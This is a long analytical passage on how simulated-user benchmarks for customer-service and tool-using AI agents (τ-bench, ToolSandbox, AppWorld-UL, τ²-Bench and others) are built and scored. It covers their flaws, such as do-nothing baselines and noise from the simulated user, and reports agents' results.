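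This is a reasonable thing for a company to measure, because customers with the same problem will describe it in different words. But a run can also fail because the model playing Mei left out her second request, and pass^k counts that failure like any other. Pass^k therefore measures the agent and the simulated customer together. Changing the model that plays the customer, or its temperature, can change pass^k even if the agent stays the same.

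Repeated trials are also expensive. Running the airline tasks with GPT-5-nano, a small model, can use about 60 million tokens, the word fragments that developers pay for, according to *Tau2*, Inspect Evals' public implementation of the successor benchmark.

### An agent that does nothing

Some τ-bench tasks are designed to have no solution. For example, a customer might ask to cancel a ticket that the airline doesn't refund. The agent should look up the ticket, apply the rule and refuse, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one. If the task also requires no strings in the agent's replies, both factors of the reward start at 1, and the agent gets the full reward unless it changes the database.

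Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested how much this helps useless agents. An agent that ended the conversation immediately scored 38% on airline tasks and 6% on retail tasks. Another agent, which printed all the data it had access to, scored 40% and 9.6% because it also passed the tasks that leave the database unchanged and require only a trivial string such as "4".

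The 38% exceeds the roughly 35% that GPT-4o got on airline tasks in the original paper. An agent that does nothing compares even better on pass^k, the measure of reliability, because it behaves the same way every time and its score stays at 38% for any k. In the public repository of Yao and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the best airline result of 2024, with 46.0% for k = 1, 32.6% for k = 2 and 22.5% for k = 4. For k = 2 and above, every agent with figures in that table scored below 38%. Four of the 13 agents on Princeton's page for the original airline tasks also score below 38% on a single attempt.

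These tasks are still useful. An agent that talks to the customer can give in and cancel the ticket, and this mistake would go undetected in a benchmark without impossible requests. Capable agents fail some of these tasks because they are too willing to help, so one can't correct the scores by subtracting 38 points from each. However, the grader can't distinguish a justified refusal from no answer. Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers always publish the scores of trivial agents, so that readers know the baseline.

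Researchers who need tasks in which mistakes have consequences have had to discard much of the benchmark. *ReIn* (2026), which studies how agents recover from errors, dropped tasks whose reference answers leave the database unchanged, tasks with no reference answer, and tasks that ended in a transfer to a human. It kept 27 of the 50 airline tasks and 71 of the 115 retail tasks.

The audit also shows the limits of checklists. Zhu and colleagues gave τ-bench full marks for verified reference answers and solvable tasks because the τ-bench paper describes manual checks of both. Cuadron and colleagues went through the tasks and found the contradictory answers that those checks had missed.

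### ToolSandbox: limits on what the user knows

Lu and colleagues at Apple built their simulated user in the same year as τ-bench, but with different concerns. ToolSandbox has 1,032 scenarios on a simulated phone, with 34 tools for functions such as contacts, messages, reminders and settings. GPT-4o plays the phone's owner and has only one tool, which ends the conversation.

At first the simulated user received only a goal, such as sending a message to a friend. This led to two kinds of failure. In some conversations, the simulated user made up answers when the agent asked for something the goal didn't mention. It also had trouble telling whether the agent had finished, because it had no description of a correct result. In other conversations, the agent's messages led the simulated user to drop its role and stop following its instructions.

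Lu and colleagues added a "knowledge boundary" and a few example dialogues to the brief. The knowledge boundary states what the user knows and doesn't know, and includes part of the expected result. The agent can't see the example dialogues. With both additions, the simulated user invented facts and strayed from its instructions less often, though it still did both. Some τ-bench briefs also say what a customer doesn't know, for example that she doesn't remember her order number, but τ-bench's designers focused mostly on making the outcome unique.

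The scoring differs more. Each scenario has milestones, which are events that have to happen. In one scenario, the user wants to send a message while the phone's cellular service is off. The four milestones are that the service is on, the agent searches the contacts correctly, it calls the messaging tool with the right details, and the message appears in the phone's database. The agent can search before or after it turns on the service, but it has to do both before it calls the messaging tool, so the milestones form a directed graph rather than a list. The grader tries every way of matching milestones to turns that respects this order, rates the similarity between each milestone and its matched turn from 0 to 1, and keeps the highest average.

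There are also minefields, events that must not happen. In one impossible task, the agent has to calculate a time difference without any way to find out the current time. GPT-4 made up a time and called the calculation tool, which was the minefield. The final score is

score = score_M+ × 𝟙(score_M− = 0),

where score_M+ is the average for milestones, score_M− the one for minefields, and 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Any contact with a minefield reduces the score to zero.

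τ-bench compares final databases, so an agent can take any route to the right one. Lu and colleagues therefore go too far when they criticize it for requiring the agent's actions to match a single predetermined sequence. A fairer criticism is that τ-bench accepts only one final database, as in the task with the checked bags. Milestones allow looser matches, show where an agent went wrong, and give credit for unfinished work. An agent that turned on the service and found the contact but never sent the message would have reached two of four milestones. It would get no credit under τ-bench, and customers would probably judge it the same way.

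An agent that does and says nothing never triggers a minefield, so a scenario for an impossible task also needs at least one milestone that requires it to act or reply.

### τ³-bench and where scores stand

In March 2026, Sierra released τ³-bench, which extends the work of Yao and colleagues to company documents and spoken conversation. In the new banking domain, the agent has to find the applicable rules in 698 documents totaling about 195,000 tokens. To resolve a disputed card payment, for example, it may have to find the policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit in the right order. At release, GPT-5.2 completed about 25% of these tasks, and only 40% when it received exactly the documents it needed, so searching is only part of the difficulty.

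In the voice version, the simulated customer calls from noisy places over poor connections and interrupts the agent. Text agents complete about 85% of the tasks if they reason before answering and about 54% if they don't. Voice agents complete 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% in realistic conditions. The most common problem occurs at the start of the call. If the agent mishears one letter of a name or confirmation code, it can't identify the customer, and everything after that fails.

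The release also included more than 75 corrections to the existing tasks, based largely on the Amazon audit. Sierra removed wrong expected actions, clarified ambiguous briefs, fixed impossible constraints and added instructions for what the customer should accept when the first choice isn't available. These added instructions settle even more of the customer's preferences in advance.

Correcting the answer key doesn't by itself stop the benchmark from rewarding agents that do nothing. When Cuadron and colleagues corrected the task with the $150 certificate, the right answer became leaving the database unchanged, which a silent agent also does. At least three of their other corrections do the opposite, replacing an empty answer with a booking, a change or a cancellation. It may help more to grade the conversation too, as in the version that Inspect Evals maintains, where a language model checks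 the airline conversations against goals written in plain language. A silent agent should fail a goal that requires it to explain a refusal, but the grade then depends on another model's judgment.

Scores have risen a lot since 2024. In Inspect Evals' runs, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer, GPT-5 scored 82.5% on retail tasks and 58.0% on airline tasks. In August 2026, AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail*, an index of published results, listed Claude Opus 4.6 first with 91.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 second with 91.7%. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers, measured 80.2% for Claude Fable 5 on airline tasks in October 2026.

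On the original retail tasks, 92% is the highest score that Cuadron and colleagues thought possible, and a higher one would suggest that an agent had learned the faulty answers. An agent that scores 92% on the corrected tasks still has room to improve. Sierra has complained that developers rarely publish the prompts, settings and computing budgets behind their results, and it asks for complete transcripts on its own leaderboard. In December 2025, Princeton withdrew all results for one type of agent from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the file of worked examples that the agent used contained tasks from the test. Inspect Evals gives a standard error of 7.1 percentage points for its airline score, so one pass through 50 tasks can't separate two agents that differ by five points.

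### "Real customers make mistakes too"

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated customer sometimes miscalculates, forgets things or departs from its instructions. They defend this by arguing that real customers do too, and that an agent has to cope with them.

This argument has some merit. An agent that gets a muddled message should ask what the customer means, whether a person or a model wrote it. For comparing agents, it may also be enough that each one meets about the same share of simulated customers that make errors. Lu and colleagues found simulated-user errors in about 8% of conversations with each of three agents.

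The defense fails because τ-bench grades the agent against the customer's brief, even when the simulated customer departs from it. If a real Mei forgot her own rule and asked for the exchange, the shop would carry it out, and she would either be satisfied or complain later. If the simulated Mei forgets it, the agent carries out the exchange and gets a reward of zero, because the resulting database doesn't match the one her brief implies. The agent can't prevent this, since it can't see the brief and has no reason to doubt a clear request. To allow for human error, a benchmark would have to judge the agent by what the customer actually told it.

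Some mistakes help the agent instead. Zheng and colleagues point out that a simulated user who reveals a constraint too early, or makes up a convenient detail, can lead an agent to succeed where it would have failed with a customer who followed the instructions. So we can't treat the score as a lower bound either. Finding out whether people make the same mistakes as the models that imitate them takes experiments like the one in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, which replaced the simulated customer with people and kept the agent and the reward the same.

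The choice of customer model affects scores. Zheng and colleagues kept the same agent, Qwen3-MoE-235B, and the standard τ²-bench way of prompting the customer, and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success on retail tasks ranged from 32.6% to 56.0%. They then brought back the stack from the old telephone simulators, this time with a language model that uses a few fixed operations to update the list of what the customer still has to do before it writes each message. With Qwen3-MoE-235B in both roles, this raised success on retail tasks from 50.4% to 64.4% and lowered it on airline tasks from 47.2% to 42.4%. The drop on airline tasks might mean that the standard customer had been accidentally helping the agent, but with only 50 tasks, even at five runs each, it could also be noise.

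Mistakes by the simulated customer affect pass^k the most. If the customer ruins 5% of runs at random, even a perfect agent gets a pass^8 of only 0.95⁸, or 66%. These mistakes also matter more as agents improve. A customer who spoils 2% of runs causes a small part of the failures when the agent fails 39% of retail tasks, as GPT-4o did, but a quarter of them when the agent fails 8%.

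## Removing information so that the agent has to ask

τ-bench's simulated customer has a lot to do. She raises her requests, answers questions, responds to proposals and decides when the conversation is over. Some designers give the user a much smaller part. They think the user matters to a test mainly because she knows things that the agent doesn't. So they take a task that agents can already solve alone, remove a fact from it and give the fact to someone the agent can ask. The designer then knows which question the agent should ask and what a correct result looks like. BFCL's missing-parameter tasks also leave out a fact, but their script supplies it on the next turn even if the agent never asks.

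### How AppWorld-UL changes a task

Chen and colleagues built AppWorld-UL from AppWorld, an older benchmark of errands in nine simulated apps, including ones for mail, shopping and music. In AppWorld, the agent gets a complete request and works alone. A program then compares the apps' data before and after the errand and runs tests on the changes, so the agent can take any route to the right result. Chen and colleagues changed each of 34 kinds of errand in three ways.

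One way to make the agent ask is to underspecify the goal. In one errand, a man called Chad has asked the user about working out, and the user wants the agent to attach a saved workout note to a drafted reply and send it. The designers put two such notes in the starting state S₀, one with a workout plan and one about motivation, so the agent can't tell which one the user means. The tests E require the right note to reach Chad, and the knowledge set K contains one question, which note to attach, and its answer, the one about motivation.

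Other goals become infeasible. For example, a user who left someone off the invitation to a company celebration tells the agent to forward it to them. The address the user gives doesn't exist, so the mail app returns an error. K contains the correct address, which the user provides once the agent reports the problem. The tests check that the invitation went to the correct address.

The remaining kind of change requires the agent to confirm an action with the user. In another version of the invitation errand, several coworkers never received the email, but the user left out only one of them by mistake. The agent has to ask before forwarding it to anyone, and K contains a yes for one name and a no for four others.

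The benchmark has 306 tasks with one kind of gap and 210 that combine two or three. Each change took about six hours of manual work. As a check, a reference solution given the answers in K must pass every test.

The language model that plays the user answers questions that match an entry in K and deflects the rest. Before replying, it has to name the entry it is relying on. Some tasks also list questions the agent shouldn't ask. For example, if a coffee maker is cheap enough that the user's conditions for confirmation don't apply, and the agent asks for confirmation anyway, the simulated user replies that it didn't need to ask.

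This narrow role seems to make the user more dependable. Chen and colleagues read 312 of the simulated user's replies and found four wrong. With three different models playing the user, GPT-5.5's score ranged from 39.2% to 44.5%, while a similar change of user model on τ²-bench's retail tasks moved another agent's score by more than 23 points. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on database questions. Ordinary simulated users mishandled up to 67.4% of the questions they should have refused, such as requests for the solution itself. A user that first had to sort each question into one of three types mishandled as few as 2.7%.

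### Asking and acting

An agent passes an AppWorld-UL task only if its work passes all the tests and it asks every required question. The second condition excludes lucky guesses. When the user refused to answer anything, GPT-5.5 still produced the right result in 24.5% of the underspecified tasks. A stricter score counts an errand only if the agent passes every variation of it, such as the same request with different names and items.

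Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 48.6% of tasks and scoring 30.2% on the stricter measure. GPT-5.5 passed 41.8% of tasks, and GLM 5.1, the best open model, passed 38.9%. Opus passed 35.7% of the tasks that combine several gaps. These agents acted by writing short programs. When Opus used ordinary function calls instead, it passed only 27.3% of all tasks, so the harness mattered more than the choice among these three models.

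Infeasible and underspecified tasks have exactly one required question each, which makes it possible to separate asking from acting.

| Model | Infeasible: asked | Infeasible: passed | Underspecified: asked | Underspecified: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.4% | 61.8% | 61.8% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.4% | 61.8% | 51.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 71.6% | 55.9% | 43.1% | 33.3% |
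| GLM 5.1 | 72.5% | 51.0% | 44.1% | 36.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.4% | 41.2% | 51.0% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 80.4% | 34.3% | 48.0% | 25.5% |

DeepSeek asked the right question in as many infeasible tasks as GPT-5.5 but passed little more than half as many. When it asked, it completed the task 43% of the time, against 77% for GPT-5.5. The pass rate alone would not show that DeepSeek's problem came after the question. Chen and colleagues describe agents that got a good answer and then forgot an earlier requirement, or asked several things at once and mixed up the replies.

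Every model asked less often in the underspecified tasks. An impossible request tends to produce an error message or an empty search, which alerts the agent to the problem. A request that matches two workout notes produces no error, so an agent that opens the first note may never notice the other.

Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-5.5 all the contents of K at the start, which raised its success rate from 41.8% to 78.1%, compared with 85.3% on the original AppWorld tasks. Most of the added difficulty therefore comes from having to ask. However, 78.1% may overstate how well the agent would do with only the missing facts, because a list of questions and answers also warns it which problems it will run into.

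### Bug reports without the details

Programming is a natural place for this method because bug reports are often vague and test suites can check the repair. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, started from the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, which reviewers had judged complete enough to work from. GPT-4o rewrote each one as a short summary that conveyed the general problem but left out the details needed to solve it. The agents then worked under three conditions:

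- In the full condition, the agent gets the original report and no contact with the user.
- In the hidden condition, it gets the summary and no contact.
- In the interactive condition, it gets the summary and can question a simulated user who has the original report and knows which files need changing.

Every model did significantly better with questions than without them, but significantly worse than with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report score by asking questions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of theirs, DeepSeek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

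These percentages overstate how much of the loss asking made good, because agents also solved some tasks from the summary alone. The share of the loss recovered is

(interactive − hidden) / (full − hidden).

The largest improvement over the hidden condition that Vijayvargiya and colleagues report is 74%. If a model improved by that much and reached 80% of its full score, its hidden score was 46% of the full one, and asking recovered 34 of the 54 points lost, or 63%. A smaller improvement would mean a smaller share, so this calculation gives an upper limit, which is about 77% for Sonnet 4 and 33% for Llama.

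In this experiment, the instructions told the agents that details were missing and that they should ask for them, because otherwise they hardly ever did. The results therefore measure how well agents question a user and use the answers. A separate experiment tested whether agents notice that something is missing, by giving them either the full report or the summary and letting them choose whether to ask. With the strongest encouragement to ask, Sonnet 4 failed to do so in 18% of cases with a summary and asked unnecessarily in 3% of cases with a full report. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, while Llama nearly always did, even in 93% of cases with a full report.

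GPT-4o's summaries should have been easy to recognize as incomplete, because they contain less code and fewer error messages and steps for reproducing the bug than real programmers' incomplete reports do. A model that can't tell these summaries from full reports would probably have even more trouble with a report that looks thorough but omits one important condition.

### Facts that arrive over several turns

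A person planning a trip rarely lists every preference, and may only hint at some of them. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests agents with this kind of user. The agent learns where and when the user is traveling, then has to choose flights, hotels, restaurants and other services from lists of mostly unsuitable options. The user starts with several hidden preferences and reveals one indirectly when the agent asks about a relevant subject. For example, a user who wants a direct flight might mention a packed schedule. If the conversation makes no progress for several turns, the user volunteers a preference.

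For each part of the trip, the best option earns 1 point, any other correct option earns 0.8, and anything else earns zero. When models could submit only one option for each part, GPT-4o had the highest average score of the 11 models, at 0.33. Claude Sonnet 4 drew out the most preferences by asking, but only 26% of them. When models could submit several options and keep the best result, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71, even though the share of preferences it uncovered fell from 27% to 15%. Much of that gain must have come from submitting more of the available options. These models are all old now, but a tester could still mistake a high score for evidence that the agent understood the user.

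UserBench fixes the user's preferences before the conversation starts, and the agent learns them gradually. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) also lets the user's wishes change, and keeps an exact answer key by working backward from the original task. Suppose that task is to book a table in Brooklyn for someone who is vegan. A language model generates a mistake for the user to make earlier, such as saying New York instead of Brooklyn, and an earlier task, such as finding a restaurant. The user can then reveal a fact late, correct one, or switch from finding the restaurant to booking it. By the last message, the request is the same as the original, so the original checker can mark the result.

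Tack and colleagues did this to existing problems in mathematics, database queries, web research and programming. In the main test, each kind of change occurs twice, which produces up to seven user messages.

| Model | Mathematics | Database queries | Web research | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0% → 80.5% | 80% → 71% | 65% → 57% | 86% → 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0% → 82.0% | 75% → 72% | 51% → 40% | 86% → 84% |
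| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5% → 78.5% | 76% → 53% | 36% → 15% | 76% → 76% |

The figures show the success rate with the single request, then with the changing one. Gemini's drop on programming is only one task out of 50. GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to zero on programming because it used up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn, so its drop reflects the limit as much as the model's understanding of what the user wanted.

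Switching the task hurt performance most. In mathematics, GPT 5.5 scored 96.0% when the user revealed two facts late, 97.0% after two corrections and 87.5% after two switches. On database queries with switches, restating the user's current goal and conditions at every turn raised its score from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached with a single request. So the model lost track of some goals, but it also sometimes failed when the goal had just been restated.

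In this design, the user's messages follow a schedule and the agent never has to ask for anything. It tests whether an agent can update its understanding of the request, which AppWorld-UL's agents also need to do after they get an answer. However, only the last result counts, so an agent that booked a table in New York before the correction would still pass if it got the final request right.

### A gap that the designer chose

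All these tests depend on the designer's idea of what is missing. If Mei Davis's rule for choosing between a return and an exchange were the only entry in K, an agent that asked whether she would prefer store credit would be told to decide for itself, even though the real Mei might have had an opinion. Chen and colleagues accept that they can't list every reasonable question, so their score doesn't penalize extra ones.

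Designers also tend to remove facts whose absence is easy to notice. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) try to make gaps harder to see in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Their 300 programming and database tasks average 3.8 gaps each, and the agent can see many of them only after it starts work. A request to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database seems clear until the agent finds that nothing there defines "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the data, and 11% when it had only the request.

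An agent should also look for information before it asks. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, distinguishes between facts that an agent can infer from the user's history and facts that only the user can supply. The best agent asked about 44.3% of the facts that only the user could supply. AppWorld-UL has no such history, so it can't test whether a question about the user's tastes was necessary.

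The assumption that the user has perfect knowledge is harder to defend. AppWorld-UL's users can be wrong at first, but a good question always leads to the answer. One user asks to return everything from the last 32 orders, then changes this to the last four when the agent points out that the account has fewer than 32. Ambig-SWE's user can say "I don't have that information", but this user has the complete report, so the agent could usually do without the missing fact. Outside a benchmark, the person who reports a bug may not know what the correct behavior is, and the agent has to investigate further or proceed cautiously. *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), a paper on research agents, records how often each type of question is answered "unknown" and suggests using this to decide when to search instead. Questions about region alone, for instance, tended to yield little.

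### What a question costs

If asking questions doesn't lower an agent's score, its best strategy is to ask about everything. AppWorld-UL reports what share of an agent's questions were necessary, but this doesn't affect the score. UserBench has an additional analysis that gives less credit for later correct choices, dividing the credit at turn i by i + 1, but its main score ignores the number of questions. Qian and colleagues say they don't measure the balance between speed and understanding. Ambig-SWE tells agents to contact the user no more than three times, but an agent can put several questions in one message. Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per task and Qwen 3 Coder asked about six, but they obtained roughly the same amount of information.

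HiL-Bench puts the price in a separate score called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that address a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the questions resolve:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an Ask-F1 of 57.5% and GPT-5.4 had 32.1%. Within three attempts, they solved 90.7% and 86.0% of those tasks when given all the missing information, but 39.3% and 17.3% when they had to ask for it. An agent that asks moderately good questions still has a low pass rate because missing one gap is enough to fail a task.

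Ask-F1 penalizes sensible questions that nobody foresaw, which is the weakness Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid. A language model compares each question with the designer's list and returns "irrelevant question" if nothing matches, which lowers the score. Trinh and colleagues used several rounds of human review to make the lists reliable, but reviewers can't anticipate every question. Trinh and colleagues also say that no earlier measure penalized excessive questions, although *iPrefBench* credits Ask-before-Plan, from 2024, with penalizing both missed and unnecessary ones.

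Trinh and colleagues also used these rewards and penalties to train a model, Qwen3 32B. A useful question earned +0.3 and an irrelevant or repeated one −0.1, with a further reward at the end for the share of gaps found. Under the per-question rewards alone, asking raises the expected score whenever the question has more than a one in four chance of being useful. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming. The right threshold for a product would depend on who answers and how much harm a wrong guess does, so no fixed pair of values can suit every product.

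Other designers set a budget. In *BIRD-INTERACT*, the number of clarifying turns allowed is

τ = m + λ,

where m is the number of ambiguities in the task and λ stands for the user's patience, normally 3. A freer version gives the agent 6 + 2m + 2λ points to spend on all its actions, and asking the user is among the most expensive. With four ambiguities, this comes to seven turns in the first version and 20 points in the second. GPT-5 came last of seven models on the opening questions in the first version, with 14.5%, and first in the second, with 29.2%. When it received the clarifications that other models had obtained, its results in the first version improved considerably, so it had been better at writing queries than at finding out what to write.

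The number of questions an agent may ask can change which agent looks best. *Clarify-Then-Search* allowed one, two or three questions and found that the models' ranking changed with the limit. An agent allowed one question needs to pick the most important one, while an agent allowed three needs to ask a good series. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) varied the limit on airline and retail tasks. Average success rose from about 15% without questions to over 21% with a moderate number, then leveled off or fell as the limit increased.

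The number of questions only roughly measures the burden on the user, since one question that takes a paragraph to answer can be more tiresome than three that take a word each. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) therefore also penalizes long messages, which in its main runs means those over 100 words from the agent or 50 from the user. Asking also takes the agent time. When *PersonaCUABench* (2026) forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question, the agent took more steps in every group of tasks, and completion didn't improve significantly in any of them.

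Questions that the agent is required to ask should not be penalized. An agent serving Mei has to verify her identity and get her consent before it changes her order, and applying the same penalty to every question would encourage it to skip both. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) therefore limits only optional questions on τ-bench. The agent still has to carry out the steps that the shop's policy requires, but they don't count toward the limit.

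## Letting the user act as well as talk

Mei Davis, AppWorld-UL's users and the programmer with a vague bug report can only talk to the agent. When Barres and colleagues released τ²-Bench in June 2025, they argued that such benchmarks treat the user as a passive source of information. In technical support, the customer also has to look at the phone, describe what it shows, change a setting such as airplane mode and report what happened.

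τ²-Bench offers an alternative called dual control, in which the user has tools too. It keeps τ-bench's shop and airline, where customers still only talk, and adds a phone company, where the agent has 13 tools for the company's records and the user has 30 for a mock phone. Half of the user's tools read information, such as the status bar or a speed test result, and the rest change the phone's state, for instance by restarting it or reseating the SIM card.

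Some repairs require the agent and the user to take turns acting. Suppose the company has suspended a phone line because of an unpaid bill. The agent sends a payment request, the user opens it and pays, the agent checks the payment and lifts the suspension, and the user restarts the phone. If the agent doesn't mention the restart, the user is left without service even though the company's records are correct.

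### Two players and one state

Barres and colleagues describe the setting as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). "Decentralized" means that each player chooses their own actions, "partially observable" that neither sees everything, and "Markov" that what happens next depends only on the current state and the current action. In symbols, the process is the tuple

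(S, {A_i}, {O_i}, T, R, U, M), with i ∈ {agent, user}.

S is the set of possible states. A state combines the company's database, the phone's database and a history of everything the players have said and done:

S = S_db,agent ⊗ S_db,user ⊗ S_history.

A_i contains the actions open to player i, who can call one of their own tools or send a message from M, the set of possible messages. O_i contains what player i can observe, which is the output of their own tool calls and the other player's messages. Only one player acts at a time. The transition function T maps the state and action to the next state and observation. R maps the state to a reward between 0 and 1, and U contains the instructions, which are the user's brief and the agent's policy.

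The agent can't read the phone or see which tools the user has called, so if the user says that airplane mode is off, the agent has to take his word for it. The two databases still affect each other. For example, mobile data abroad works only if the company has enabled roaming on the line and the user has switched it on in the phone's settings.

τ-bench's formal model included the simulated customer in the environment, whereas in the Dec-POMDP the customer is a player and the transition function T covers only software.

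### A program that builds tasks out of faults

τ-bench's designers wrote and rewrote each brief by hand. The telecom tasks come from a program that combines single faults. Three sets of function calls define each fault:

- Initialization functions create the fault, for example by turning airplane mode on.
- Solution functions repair it, using only tools that the agent or the user has.
- Assertion functions check the final state, for example that the phone's service status is "connected".

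The designers sorted the faults into 15 groups, keeping faults that exclude each other or are alternatives together. To build a task, the program picks at most one fault from each group and combines their function calls. It then runs the initialization and the whole solution, checking that the problem persists until the last repair and that every assertion holds at the end. This process produces 2,285 tasks, from which Barres and colleagues drew a balanced set of 114.

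The user can complain about cellular service, mobile data or picture messages. Picture messages need mobile data, which needs cellular service. A service complaint takes 2.3 actions to resolve on average, a data complaint 4.3 and a picture-message complaint 6.0, with a maximum of 12.

In one task, John Smith's phone has shown "No Service" for a few hours. The initialization turns on airplane mode and unseats the SIM card. The solution is to toggle airplane mode and reseat the card, both with John's tools, and the only assertion is that the phone has service. John's brief includes his name and phone number. He should follow the agent's suggestions, show mild frustration if the first one doesn't work, and consider the problem solved when the status bar shows a signal.

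In the conversation Barres and colleagues print, the agent finds John's account and asks whether airplane mode is on and he sees any signal bars. John checks and reports that airplane mode is on and there are no bars. He turns it off when the agent asks, but still has no signal. The agent then asks about the SIM card, which the phone shows as invalid, and suggests taking it out and putting it back. The signal returns and John ends the conversation. The agent makes one tool call and John makes four. The agent also has to use some judgment, because its policy includes reseating as a recommended step for a card listed as "Missing" but has no instructions for an invalid one.

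The grader runs only the assertions, so the agent can try things in any order. An agent that does nothing fails John's task because his phone starts out broken. This is a clear improvement on τ-bench's airline tasks, where such an agent scored 38%. A do-nothing agent may still pass tasks where the right response is to transfer the customer to a human, since those have no completed repair to check.

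The program's checks guarantee that a repair exists, but not that a careful agent following the policy will find it or that the user's brief is clear. The 2,285 tasks also recombine a small set of faults, so they are far less varied than one might expect from their number.

### What changes when the agent works alone

Models from early 2025 did poorly on the telecom tasks. OpenAI's gpt-4.1 succeeded in 74% of retail tasks and 56% of airline tasks, but only 34% of telecom tasks. To find out how much of the difficulty came from dealing with the user, Barres and colleagues ran gpt-4.1 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, in three modes.

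| Mode | What the agent receives | Who operates the phone | gpt-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | The policy | Simulated user | 34% | 42% |
| No-user | The policy, reworded for working alone, and a ticket | Agent | about 52% | about 67% |
| Oracle plan | The policy and the correct tool calls for both players | Simulated user | above default | above default, by a larger margin |

Success is 18 points lower for gpt-4.1 and 25 points lower for o4-mini when they have to work through the user. Each of the 114 tasks ran four times, so gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Barres and colleagues conclude that communication and coordination are a critical bottleneck for agents.

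Communication may not explain the whole gap, because the two modes also differ in what the agent is told at the start. In no-user mode the agent gets a ticket that summarizes the problem and the criteria for success. John's ticket gives his name, number and symptoms, and says that he will consider the matter resolved when the status bar shows a signal. In default mode that last fact is in his private brief. This makes little difference for John, since anyone would guess it. It could matter more for a customer whose brief requires "excellent" internet speed. An agent that has raised the speed from nothing to fair might stop there unless the simulated user objects.

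The agent in no-user mode also holds every tool, so it sees whatever the phone displays. When John checked his network status, the phone listed an invalid SIM card as well as airplane mode. He didn't mention the card because the agent hadn't asked about it, so the agent learned of the second fault only after the first repair failed. Working alone on the same task, the agent saw both faults after a single check. The delay is a communication problem in a broad sense, but it depends on what the simulated user reports as well as on how clearly the agent asks.

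No-user mode also removes the simulated user's mistakes. These probably explain only a small part of the gap, since Barres and colleagues found that the simulated user made task-blocking errors in 6% of the telecom conversations they checked.

A cleaner experiment would change one thing at a time. The agent could receive the ticket but still have to work through the user, which would measure how much the success criteria help. Or a simple program could carry out whatever the agent asked and return the phone's full output, which would remove the user's omissions. None of the three modes uses either setup. The drops of 18 and 25 points therefore combine the effects of losing the ticket and losing direct control of the phone, and the share that comes from poor explanations is unknown.

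Both models did better with the oracle plan, when they knew the right steps and only had to get the user through them, so part of their trouble in default mode was working out the repair. A more detailed policy, with a workflow for each complaint, helped slightly in the default and no-user modes but lowered both models' scores when combined with the oracle plan. Barres and colleagues suspect that having a workflow as well as the answer confused the agents.

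Agents failed most long tasks with or without a user. In default mode, success fell almost to zero when a task needed more than seven actions. The advantage of working alone shrank from 30 or 40 points on short tasks to less than 20 on long ones, which Barres and colleagues take as a hint that communication isn't the only bottleneck. That seems right, because with a default score near zero, an advantage of less than 20 points means that agents working alone still failed about four in five long tasks. But the narrower gap doesn't show that communication matters less in long tasks, since the default score could hardly have been lower.

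### An office administrator, a retired librarian and nobody in particular

Each telecom task also has one of three personas, which Barres and colleagues assigned at random. The "easy" one is a 41-year-old office administrator who knows the common functions of her phone, listens patiently and gives detailed feedback on every instruction. The "hard" one is a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technical terms baffling, shares information only when someone asks for it, and worries that restarting the phone will delete the photos of her grandchildren. With the third option, "none", the simulated user gets no description at all. (The briefs don't specify a sex, and the caller's name is still John Smith.)

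Agents did better with the easy persona than with the hard one, an anxious librarian. But tasks with no persona were about as hard as those with the librarian, and sometimes harder. Barres and colleagues take this as a reason to test agents with well-defined personas before deployment.

The instructions may explain this. All simulated users have general instructions to disclose information gradually and wait for the agent to ask, which is close to how the librarian behaves. Only the office administrator has instructions to volunteer detailed feedback. So the user with no persona may be reticent by default, and the easy persona may be unusually helpful.

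The result could also come from how the personas were distributed. Each task has only one persona, so the three groups contain different tasks, about 38 in each if the split was even. Success depends heavily on the number of actions a task needs, and a few more long tasks in the "none" group would lower its score. Barres and colleagues tested all four models on the same split, so agreement between the models doesn't rule this out. Running every task with all three personas would settle whether the distribution caused the result. That would triple the price, but a run of all three domains cost only about $40.

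### What the tools do for the simulated user

Barres and colleagues argue that giving a simulated user 30 tools leaves it fewer ways to go wrong. If the agent asks what the user's status bar shows, the model playing the user can check the simulated phone instead of inventing an answer. Sierra adds that such a user won't make up settings that don't exist or contradict itself about the network. The designers also had to keep the user from becoming too capable, since a user who could diagnose the phone wouldn't need support. The tools therefore return short, readable descriptions, and the user may call one only when the agent has requested it.

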